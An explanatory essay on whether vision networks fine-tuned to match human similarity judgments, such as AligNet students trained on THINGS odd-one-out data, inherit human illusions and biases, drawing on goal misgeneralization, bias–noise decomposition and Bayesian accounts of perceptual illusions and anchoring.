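# Do networks aligned with human judgments inherit human illusions, stereotypes and errors?

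## What it means to align a network with human judgments

A neural network encodes each input, such as a photograph, as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers call this list the network's representation of the input. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two photographs count as similar if their points lie close together. Psychologists have long collected people's judgments of how similar pairs of things are and drawn maps from them. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, here a network and a group of people, treat the same pairs as similar or different. The term also covers training that increases this agreement. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on measuring and increasing alignment in cognitive science, neuroscience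 and machine learning.

A human-aligned model is a network that has been trained further so that its representations match human judgments. Its designers hope that a network that organizes the world roughly as people do will also handle new inputs as people would. But human judgments reflect biases as well as knowledge. People see lines of equal length as unequal, judge strangers' character from their faces, and make systematic errors about probability. A network that learns to match their judgments might acquire some of these biases too. Whether it does depends a good deal on how it is trained.

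### Many rules fit the same data

A network could be trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It could sort these photographs perfectly using either the shape of the animal or the color of the ground. The designer intended it to use shape, but we can tell which rule it learned only by testing it on a new kind of photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach.

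The intended generalization is the behavior on new inputs that the designer wanted the learner to learn from the examples. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs an inductive bias because the data alone never single out one rule, so having one is not in itself an error, although it can favor the wrong rule.

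*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in general terms. Training searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings of the network's adjustable numbers may both score well on that data but give different outputs on new data. Which one training finds depends on the inductive bias and on chance, such as the numbers' random starting values.

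Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it could learn by imitating a partner bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, skillfully avoiding obstacles, even as the penalties accumulated. Only the right order had ever been rewarded, but during training the agent could visit the spheres in that order by following its partner. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This was also a failure to generalize, but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent was not pursuing a coherent goal.

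*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to go to the end of the level instead. It distinguishes this failure, misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what the designers want. Matching human judgments is meant to remedy misgeneralization, but it can introduce misspecification. A network that learns a wrong rule from sound judgments has misgeneralized. If the judgments contain an illusion and the network reproduces it, the training has worked but the objective was wrong.

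More varied training data also help. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present. It kept collecting protective shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended. But a designer has to know which variation is missing from the data, such as cows on beaches.

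Human-like representations would change the network's inductive bias instead. If a network already encodes a cow on a beach close to a cow in a meadow, and both far from an empty meadow, then a rule about animals is easier to learn than one about grass. Ordinary vision networks often don't organize images this way. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, show photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background color and texture.

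More alignment does not necessarily help. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that object-recognition models that perform better often match human judgments less well. They also cite a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that networks with very high or very low alignment with people learned well from few examples, while networks in the middle did worse.

### Odd-one-out triplets

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduces AligNet, a method intended to organize vision networks' representations in a human-like way. It starts from people's answers to odd-one-out triplets, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, nearly everyone picks the cake, thereby judging the tapir and sheep to be the most similar pair. The public THINGS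 dataset holds 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object with one photograph each.

A network can do the same task. The similarity of each pair of images is the dot product of the network's vectors for them, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The image left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

Guessing would match the human choice one time in three. No network could match it every time, because people disagree. If two thirds of people pick the same image from a triplet, a network that always gives the same answer for that triplet can match at most two thirds of their choices. The best score any network could reach is called the noise ceiling, and for THINGS it is 66.67%.

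For training one needs probabilities, which show how close a call was. AligNet gets them from a softmax over the three similarities. For images *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that the pair {*a*, *b*} is the most similar one is

$$q(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where *S* stands for the similarities and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Suppose a network gives fox and cat a similarity of 2.0, fox and starfish 1.0, and cat and starfish 0.5, with τ = 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and they add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The network therefore makes the starfish the odd one out with a probability of 63%, the cat with 23% and the fox with 14%.

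### How AligNet works

Fine-tuning a network directly on THINGS, which means continuing to train it on that data after its main training, works badly. THINGS has millions of answers but fewer than two thousand images, and according to Lampinen and Greff, large models quickly overfit on such a small set and lose many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried fine-tuning two networks with many training settings in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the preprint of the same study. In almost all cases, this made the network worse at recognizing ImageNet categories from one example. Even on THINGS, the fine-tuned networks did worse than networks trained with AligNet.

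The researchers first build a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a large vision model trained on pairs of images and captions. They freeze its weights and fit an affine map, **x′** = **Wx** + **b**, which turns each of the model's 1,152-number vectors into a new vector of the same size. The matrix **W** can stretch the space along directions that matter to people's choices and shrink it along others, and **b** shifts it.

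The targets for this map are soft labels, which give each possible answer a probability. THINGS does not supply these probabilities directly, since it records only which answer each person chose, not whether they hesitated. The researchers estimate them with VICE, a statistical model that describes every object by a mean and a variance on each of a set of dimensions. They draw 50 samples from the model, compute a triplet's three probabilities from each sample, and average the results. The teacher therefore learns from a model's estimate of how people's choices would divide, rather than from a direct count of those choices.

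The fitting procedure minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For one triplet, this is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over its three pairs, where *p* is the human probability and *q* is the teacher's. The fox example shows how this differs from training on bare choices. If the target is just "starfish", the loss is −ln 0.63, or 0.46, and it keeps falling as the network's probability for "starfish" approaches 1. If the target is a human split of 63, 23 and 14%, the loss is already zero, so training does not push the network to be more confident than people are.

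A penalty is added to this loss:

$$\lambda \, \lVert \mathbf{W} - \bar{w}\,\mathbf{I} \rVert_F^2$$

Here **I** is the identity matrix, *w̄* is the average of the diagonal entries of **W**, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix *w̄***I** scales every vector by the same factor. The penalty grows with the squared distance of **W** from this uniform scaling, and is meant to keep each image's neighbors roughly the same. THINGS has one photograph per kind of object, so it contains little information about, say, the differences between two poodles. The pretrained model already encodes some of these differences, and the penalty helps preserve them. The fitted map raises the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, against the ceiling of 66.67%.

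The researchers next use the teacher to generate a large new dataset. They run the roughly 1.28 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, through the teacher and sort the resulting vectors into 500 clusters. They then draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. These triplets and probabilities make up the AligNet dataset. Triplets drawn at random, without using the clusters, gave clearly worse results.

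The last step is distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Training adjusts all the student's weights, again to minimize the divergence between its triplet probabilities and the teacher's. The student's temperature is 100 and the teacher's is 1, so the student's similarities must differ by a hundred times as much to produce the same probabilities. A second penalty, proportional to the squared distance between the student's new weights and its original ones, keeps it near its pretrained state. The procedure takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining from scratch, according to *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release from MPI CBS, one of the Max Planck institutes involved.

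Human choices thus reach the student only indirectly, since no person judged the ten million triplets. Any tendency the THINGS participants shared, sound or unsound, can pass to the student only as far as VICE captures it and the map can express it. The teacher then applies it to more than a million images that the participants never saw. The student also inherits whatever structure SigLIP had before the alignment.

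### What changed in the networks

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, in which 473 people picked the odd one out from triplets of images. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The students were seven networks with different earlier training: three image classifiers of different sizes, a captioning model, two models that had learned from images without labels, and a smaller SigLIP. A student scores a point when it picks the same odd one out as most participants.

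| Type of triplet | Students before | Students after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Class boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% | 89.21% |

The coarse triplets show the largest gain. (The *Nature* text gives the range after training as 65.70 to 68.56%; the preprint's full table, used here, has the largest classifier slightly higher.) All the students end up above 61.92%, the rate at which people agree with one another. This is possible because the two figures are calculated differently. Five people answered each triplet, and for the human figure, each person's answer is compared with the majority of the other four. Suppose three people pick the lamp, one the shoe and one the pear. The three lamp-pickers match the majority of the rest and the other two do not, so agreement between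 people is 60%. A network that picks the lamp scores 100%. It can do this without judging better than the participants, as long as it lacks their individual quirks. The human figure on Levels therefore measures reliability and is not a strict ceiling, whereas on THINGS it is a ceiling because the comparison is with individual choices.

The student networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before the training, the spread of a network's three probabilities on coarse triplets had little or no correlation with how long people took to answer (−0.014 to 0.184). Afterwards, the correlations were between 0.479 and 0.506. The representations also changed as expected. In one of the classifiers, the representations of lizards had been close to those of some plants and fruits that shared their texture, color or background, and after the training they were grouped with those of other animals.

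These results show that the students agree more with people. Ordinary recognition tasks with correct labels tested whether they also generalize better. In one-shot classification, a simple classifier on top of the frozen network sees a single labeled example of each class. Across ten datasets and four networks, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and in one case, recognizing pet breeds, it rose 2.7-fold. The BREEDS benchmarks are closest to the example of the cow on the beach. In these, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. Every network improved on them. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Results were more mixed for corrupted images and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP students got slightly worse.

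To test how much of this comes from the human judgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control with the same clustering and distillation but without the fitted map, so that it used no human odd-one-out answers. The one-shot results of the two versions differed far less from each other than from those of the original networks, so most of the one-shot gain comes from copying a strong teacher. The human data added a small but statistically significant improvement, with gains in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. The evidence for BREEDS is indirect. Even the network that had served as teacher improved after training on AligNet, which the researchers took as a hint that the human data matter more there. The human data clearly improved agreement with people. The mid-sized classifier's agreement on coarse triplets rose from 36% to 56% without the human data and to 68% with them.

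The researchers also picked the 200 image pairs on which the two versions of this classifier disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the paired images were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the human-aligned version and at −0.12 with those in the control. However, the researchers told participants to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment tests agreement about meaning and doesn't show how people would have rated the images without that instruction.

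None of these tests measures illusions or stereotypes. In the tests of agreement, a network would score higher for copying a common human mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for the context in which people judge similarity, and that human representations may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgment is "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies", so perfect alignment with it "may not always be desirable for a technical system". They leave for future work how a network could learn from human knowledge without imitating human imperfections.

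## What counts as an inherited bias

A judgment is flawed only by some standard, so human bias here means a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard. The standard may be a physical measurement, a rule of logic, the definition of a category or the intention of a network's designer. People who see equal lines as unequal depart from the physical measurement. Someone who concludes from a wet street that it must have rained departs from logic, since a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Someone who calls a whale a fish departs from the zoologist's definition. Someone who pairs two photographs because both are mostly blue may be right about the colors, but departs from the intention of a designer who wanted animals grouped with animals.

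Whether a network that reproduces a human illusion has inherited a flaw can depend on what the network is for. The checker-shadow illusion is a picture of a checkerboard with a shadow falling across it. A light check inside the shadow and a dark check outside it are the same gray on the page, yet people see the one in the shadow as much lighter. They are wrong about the gray on the page but right about the paint on the board, and the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT argues in its explanation of the illusion that vision needs to work out the paint. A robot that sorts tiles by color should see the checks as people do, while software that measures light levels should not.

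This definition is close to the philosopher Thomas Kelly's, on which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares Kelly's account with a neutral one, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Inductive bias is a bias in this neutral sense. For example, people see shading as if light came from above. That is usually right, but it makes shaded discs on a flat page look like bumps and hollows, which is a human bias if the standard is the page's actual shape. According to Johnson, Kelly's account explains why people disagree about what is biased, since they may have different norms in mind.

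Some philosophers would use the word "bias" more narrowly. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. A critical review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misperception a mistake, not a bias, and takes the same view of people who repeatedly make the same logical error. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against giving the word a neutral sense in addition to its critical one. These disputes matter for whether a person deserves criticism, but a network trained on that person's answers will learn a systematic error whether or not we call it a bias.

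### Shared bias and individual noise

People's errors also differ from one person to the next. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the average of the errors bias and their variability noise. If judges give very different sentences for the same crime, sentencing is noisy. If their sentences for that crime are too harsh on average, it is biased, and it can be both. We can write person *i*'s judgment of some quantity as

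$$y_i = t + b + e_i$$

where *t* is the true value, *b* is the bias people share, and *e*ᵢ is the person's individual noise, which averages zero over people. The average squared error of a single judgment is then *b*² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose people see a 10 cm line with arrowheads as 12 cm long on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. One person's squared error then averages 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, where 4 is the squared bias and 2.25 is the variance. Averaging the judgments of 100 people divides the variance by 100 but leaves the squared bias at 4, so the squared error only falls to about 4.02. The standard error of the mean is 1.5/√100 = 0.15 cm, which puts the average almost certainly between 11.5 and 12.5 cm. With 10,000 people the standard error falls to 0.015 cm, but the average is still about 2 cm too long.

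The same thing happens to a network that learns to minimize its squared distance from these judgments. If it answers *f*, its average loss is

$$\sigma^2 + (t + b - f)^2$$

which is smallest when *f* = *t* + *b*, or 12 cm. The loss there is 2.25, whereas the correct answer of 10 cm has a loss of 6.25. Training would therefore move a network that had the right length toward the wrong one. Testing it on new people's judgments wouldn't expose the problem, because they share the bias. Nor would the noise ceiling, which falls when people disagree but not when they all make the same error. Kahneman points out that one can measure noise without knowing the correct answer. To measure bias, someone has to get out a ruler.

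People can make large errors that mostly go in the same direction, and averaging their answers cannot cancel these errors. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 students 36 questions whose answers were large numbers. The logarithm of the median answer rose only about 0.9 times as fast as the logarithm of the true value, and the slope was nearly the same for an earlier set of 98 questions. By this rule, the typical answer would be about 250,000 when the true value is one million. In *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, 190 of 238 participants had slopes below 1 when they estimated numbers of dots.

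Whether an error counts as bias or noise also depends on who makes the judgments. *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*, a review of research on estimating numbers, notes that people who tend to overestimate or underestimate keep doing so over time. These tendencies may cancel out in a large group, but a network trained on one person's answers would learn that person's tendency. Likewise, an error common in one country is a shared bias in a sample from that country but partly noise in a worldwide sample.

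With category labels, the most frequent answer takes the place of the average. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, barely more than chance, yet accuracy stayed above 90%. They then used 20 noisy labels per correct one and skewed the errors toward particular wrong digits. This did little harm until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. But the errors depended only on which digit an image showed, whereas an illusion affects particular images, and the most frequent answer for those images may well be wrong.

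Systematic errors of this kind are harder to remove. *Improving Training on Noisy Stuctured Labels* (Abid, 2020) considers detailed image labels in which annotators leave out a whole car or trace its edge only coarsely. It reports that standard training on such labels produces biased models, and that adding a much smaller set of more accurate labels gave better results.

### Copying, convergence and absorption

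A network copies a human bias if it learns the bias from training targets that are biased human judgments, as the network that learns to answer 12 cm does.

Convergence occurs when a network shows a human-like bias because it solved a similar problem on similar inputs, without human judgments as targets. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) cites several studies in which certain illusions misled networks much as they mislead people. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs or to do low-level vision tasks, such as removing noise from images. People supplied the ImageNet labels, but these only identify objects, not how long or bright anything looks.

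Absorption occurs when a network learns a human bias from text or images that people made for other purposes. For example, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, may have learned from many written descriptions of a famous illusion. The 2025 review *Illusions in Humans and AI* finds that these models increasingly match people's answers about illusions but are still prone to biases from language.

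One network can acquire biases in all three ways. If a network trained with AligNet showed a stereotype, the stereotype could have come from the captions its teacher learned from, the odd-one-out answers, or both.

### Telling the routes apart

A researcher has to show that a network has a bias before asking where the bias came from. A network that reads a 10 cm line with arrowheads as 12 cm might read every 10 cm line as 12 cm, so it also needs testing on lines without arrowheads. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) used another kind of control, pictures that resemble famous illusions but in which the difference is real, such as Müller-Lyer arrows of different lengths. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, leading models at the time, correctly identified the actual illusions but also called most of the look-alikes illusions. When the prompt described the picture as a visual illusion, they mislabeled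 nearly all of the look-alikes. Their answers seem to depend more on what they learned about famous pictures in training than on the lines in the picture shown.

The network's errors should also match people's in direction and size. If people see 12 cm, a network that answers 8 cm is wrong but does not share their bias, and one that answers 15 cm exaggerates it. A stricter test would vary the angle of the arrowheads and check whether the network's error grows and shrinks along with people's. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (2024), vision-language models fine-tuned on images without illusions scored above 75% on such images and much lower on images with color illusions. So the illusions misled the models to some extent, but their answers often matched neither the pixel values nor human perception.

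Comparing the same network before and after alignment helps to identify copying. A bias that was already there must have come from convergence or absorption. A bias that appears afterwards need not come from the human judgments, because the extra training also changes the network in other ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared their networks with similarity judgments from an experiment in which people arranged pictures on a screen. For the mid-sized classifier, the correlation was 0.056 before alignment and 0.748 after it. In the control, which was trained without the human odd-one-out answers, it was 0.444, so more than half of the gain did not depend on those answers. For the captioning model, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.739 with the human answers and to 0.393 in the control, so nearly all of the gain depended on them. These figures measure overall agreement, but a test for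 a particular bias would need the same control. Even this control doesn't remove all human influence, because its teacher had learned from captions.

Another control is to shuffle the human answers among the triplets and repeat the training. The network then sees the same images and the same mix of answers, but learns nothing about which images people find similar. A bias that appears with the real answers but not with the shuffled ones is probably copied. But training on meaningless answers could also damage the network and erase a bias it already had. Where correct answers exist, it would also help to train a second network on them, for example on measured lengths instead of judged ones. The two networks would then differ only in whether their targets contained people's errors.

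None of this distinguishes convergence from absorption, because both happen before alignment. Distinguishing them would require changing the original training, for instance by using simulated scenes with no captions or human-made pictures. The table shows the results expected if each route operated alone.

| Observation | Copying | Convergence | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias is present before alignment | No | Yes | Yes |
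| The bias appears only after training on real, unshuffled judgments | Yes | No | No |
| The bias appears in a network that learned without human text, pictures or judgments | No | Yes | No |

### The argument that alignment imports flaws

The case for expecting copied biases in a human-aligned model runs as follows:

1. People's judgments depart systematically from the standard that matters for the task.
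2. The judgments that researchers collect for training contain this bias. (Needs evidence.)
3. Training makes the network match those judgments, including the bias, as far as it can.
4. The network can express the bias. (Needs evidence.)
5. The bias carries over to new inputs. (Needs evidence.)
6. The bias affects what the network does. (Needs evidence.)

If all six premises hold, the network will make the same errors as people when someone uses it. Psychologists have documented many biases that would satisfy the first premise, and the third follows from the loss function, as in the example of the 12 cm line. The others depend on the particular dataset and network. People who hope that alignment will pass on human knowledge rely on much the same premises, with knowledge in place of bias. If they expect the network to inherit the knowledge but not the bias, they have to explain which premise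 fails only for the bias.

The training data can rule out some biases as inherited from the THINGS participants. They didn't judge the lengths of lines, the probabilities of events or the characters of strangers, so if a network trained with AligNet showed the Müller-Lyer illusion, it would not have copied it from their answers. The network could have learned a shared habit of grouping objects in a certain way from those answers, though a similarity space cannot represent every pattern in human judgments.

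The evidence on new inputs is mixed. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested three alignment methods on tasks in which people learned from images. One trained networks to use the same visual features as people, and the other two fitted them to similarity judgments. None of the methods made networks consistently more human-like than otherwise similar networks. AligNet's effects carried over more widely, but not evenly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared their networks with people's similarity ratings within single categories, agreement improved for animals and automobiles but showed no apparent change for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and automobiles. A bias might spread just as unevenly, so finding it on one kind of image would not show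 that it affects the rest.

Even a bias that carries over may not affect behavior. A network could encode that people see a 10 cm line as 12 cm, which would help it predict their answers, and still give the length as 10 cm.

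## Illusions and biases as by-products of good inference

Some human errors come from procedures that are accurate on the whole, and psychologists have explained several illusions and judgment biases this way. If the errors cannot be separated from the accuracy, a designer who wants a network to see and judge as well as people do may have to accept the errors too. The psychologists' explanations are precise enough to suggest when a machine would need the same bias.

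### Perceived speed

When two patterns of stripes drift at the same speed, the fainter one looks slower. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. They explain the illusion by assuming that the visual system's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones.

Their model is Bayesian, which means that it combines each measurement with a prior, a probability for every possible speed before the measurement. Let *v* be the true speed along a line, with negative values for motion to the left, and let *m* be the measured speed. The prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on zero with variance σ*ₚ*². The measurement adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves:

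$$p(v \mid m) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(m-v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

To find the most probable speed, we take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to *v* to zero. This gives (*m* − *v*)/σ² = *v*/σ*ₚ*², and therefore

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma^2}\, m$$

The estimate is a fraction of the measured speed that depends only on the ratio of the two variances. A faint pattern gives a noisier measurement, so σ² is larger and the estimate is lower. The table shows the results when the prior has a variance of 4 and its assumptions about the world are correct.

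| Measurement variance | Estimate for a measured speed of 10 | Average squared error of the raw measurement | Average squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.98 | 0.01 | 0.00998 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the estimate is only half the measured speed, but it halves the average squared error. Slow objects are so common that when a noisy eye gives a high reading, the object is usually moving slower than the reading. Among all the objects that give a reading of 10, the average true speed is 5, so an estimate of 5 is right on average. But an object that really moves at 10 gives readings scattered around 10, and the perceiver halves each one, so on average the object looks half as fast as it is.

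The same model explains errors in perceived direction. When a narrow rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move roughly horizontally at either contrast. Each edge by itself gives information only about motion perpendicular to it, and the edges of a narrow rhombus have nearly the same orientation, so a slower diagonal motion fits the measurements almost as well as the true one. At low contrast, the model's preference for slow motion shifts its estimate toward the diagonal.

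### The tilt illusion

A prior cannot explain every illusion this way. *Which Way Is Down?* describes the tilt illusion, in which vertical stripes appear to lean away from surrounding stripes tilted by about 15°. Neighboring parts of a natural scene tend to have similar orientations, so a simple prior should make the central stripes appear to lean the same way as the surrounding ones, but people see the opposite. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) points out a similar puzzle with single lines. Vertical lines are common, but people see a nearly vertical line as farther from vertical than it is.

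The efficient-coding hypothesis offers an explanation. The brain can represent only so much detail, and according to the hypothesis it devotes more of its capacity to common inputs. The usual measure of precision is Fisher information, *J*(θ), which is higher the more reliably the neural responses distinguish an orientation θ from its neighbors. An efficient code satisfies

$$\sqrt{J(\theta)} \propto p(\theta)$$

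where *p*(θ) is how common the orientation is. If one orientation is twice as common as another, the smallest difference that people can detect around it should be half as large.

Such a code is like a ruler with marks close together near common orientations and farther apart elsewhere, spaced so that the true orientation is equally likely to fall into any interval. Suppose a noisy reading lands on a mark, and the true orientation could be in the interval on either side. The interval toward the common orientation spans 1° and the other spans 3°. Their midpoints are 0.5° nearer and 1.5° farther away, so the best estimate, their average, is 0.5° farther from the common orientation than the mark. This estimate already accounts for the prior, because the spacing of the marks reflects it.

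Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, tested this kind of explanation in a brain scanner. Ten people each completed 1,200 trials, in which they saw a patch of stripes and then turned a line to match its orientation. The patch was surrounded either by noise with no orientation or by stripes tilted 35° left or right of vertical. The researchers estimated precision separately from people's answers and from their brain activity. With the noise surround, precision was highest for vertical and horizontal stripes, the most common orientations in photographs. With the tilted surround, precision rose in a narrow range around the surround's orientation and stayed about the same elsewhere. This pattern matches how often neighboring regions of natural images share an orientation.

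The change that produces the illusion also has a benefit. If *b*′ is the rate at which the error grows with orientation and σ is the scatter of the answers, then precision as estimated from behavior is

$$\sqrt{J} = \frac{1+b'}{\sigma}$$

If the error grows by half a degree for every degree of tilt, two patches that differ by 2° will look 3° apart. This makes them easier to tell apart unless the scatter also grows by half. In the experiment, the scatter increased near the surround's orientation, but precision still went up. The surround made people more sensitive to small differences from its orientation but less accurate about the patch's actual tilt.

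Efficient coding accounts for only part of the effect. The model predicted people's answers only when it included the assumption that they also judge whether the patch is tilted clockwise or counterclockwise of the surround. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may therefore arise when people decide on an answer, so the answers may exaggerate what they see.

### Anchoring

Judgments about numbers can show a similar trade-off, with time as the limited resource. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had shown a high number. This bias toward a number one has just considered is called anchoring.

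Resource-rational analysis, the method that Lieder and Griffiths propose, asks whether such a bias could result from making the best use of limited time and mental capacity. The best way of thinking, *h*\*, is the one that maximizes the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of getting it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left( E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}] \right)$$

Researchers first describe the problem people are solving, then make assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much effort each one takes. They work out the best algorithm under these assumptions and compare its answers with people's. If the answers differ, they revise the assumptions and try again.

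Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, applies this to anchoring. The model starts from the anchor and makes a series of small random adjustments. It always accepts an adjustment that makes the estimate more probable given what the person knows. If an adjustment makes the estimate less probable, the model accepts it with a probability equal to the new estimate's probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the estimate, but each step takes time and later steps tend to bring smaller improvements.

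A simplified example without the randomness shows why it can be best to stop early. People asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 100 °C and adjust downward. Suppose their knowledge supports an answer of 70 °C, each step halves the remaining gap of 30 °C, and the effort of each step outweighs any reduction in error smaller than 3 °C. The first three steps reduce the error by 15, 7.5 and 3.75 °C, so they are worth taking. A fourth would reduce it by less than 2 °C, so the best policy is to stop at 73.75 °C. If the effort outweighed only reductions smaller than 0.01 °C, it would be worth taking eleven steps, which would leave an error of about 0.015 °C.

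People do adjust less from an anchor when they are rushed, distracted or have been drinking alcohol. Paying them for accuracy reduces the bias when they came up with the anchor themselves, but usually has little effect when an experimenter provided it. Later experiments suggest that people who want to be accurate adjust more only if they know which direction to adjust. Lieder's model accounts for this difference. It does not by itself explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune, though Lieder notes that a number someone mentions in ordinary conversation is often a useful clue.

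### Simple rules that predict better

Resource-rational analysis treats a bias as accuracy given up to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that ignoring information can improve accuracy, even if thinking took no effort. One of their examples is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks cues in order of how often each one has pointed to the right answer. If one city has a major-league soccer team and the other doesn't, the rule picks the city with the team and ignores the remaining cues.

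Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of methods on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, which weights and adds all the cues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases. Tallying, which uses all the cues but gives them equal weight, was also more accurate than regression on new cases.

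The average squared error of a rule on new cases, like that of people's judgments, is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and noise that no rule can predict. Bias is how far off the rule would be on average if we fit it to many different samples, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2, while a flexible rule has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out the noise, the simple rule has the smaller error, 6 compared with 9. With ten times as much data, the variances might fall to 0.2 and 0.9, and the flexible rule would then have the smaller error, 0.9 compared with 4.2.

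A preference for simple rules is an inductive bias, and it can be a good one when data are scarce. It can still produce systematic errors, such as overestimating the population of small cities with successful soccer teams. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, reject the traditional view of heuristics as second-best solutions. But the advantage of simple rules depends on the problem. According to early studies that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are no more than about ten cases per cue. A network trained on millions of examples may be in a very different situation.

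### Can a theory like this explain any error?

A theorist who is free to choose the prior, the noise and the costs could make almost any error look optimal after the fact. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence for their prior or their noise model, and they adjusted their free parameter by hand for each experiment. If people had seen faint patterns as faster, someone might have proposed a prior that favors fast motion. Revising the assumptions is even one of the steps in resource-rational analysis. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational.

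One reply is that a model with few free parameters rules out many results. The speed model has only one, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Changing it a hundredfold did not alter the pattern of predictions for the rhombuses, and no value would make the model predict that people judge faint rhombuses more accurately than clear ones. An earlier experiment had found that faint stripes look faster than clear ones when they pass at more than eight cycles per second, which contradicts the model, but the same experimenter later failed to reproduce this with a better method.

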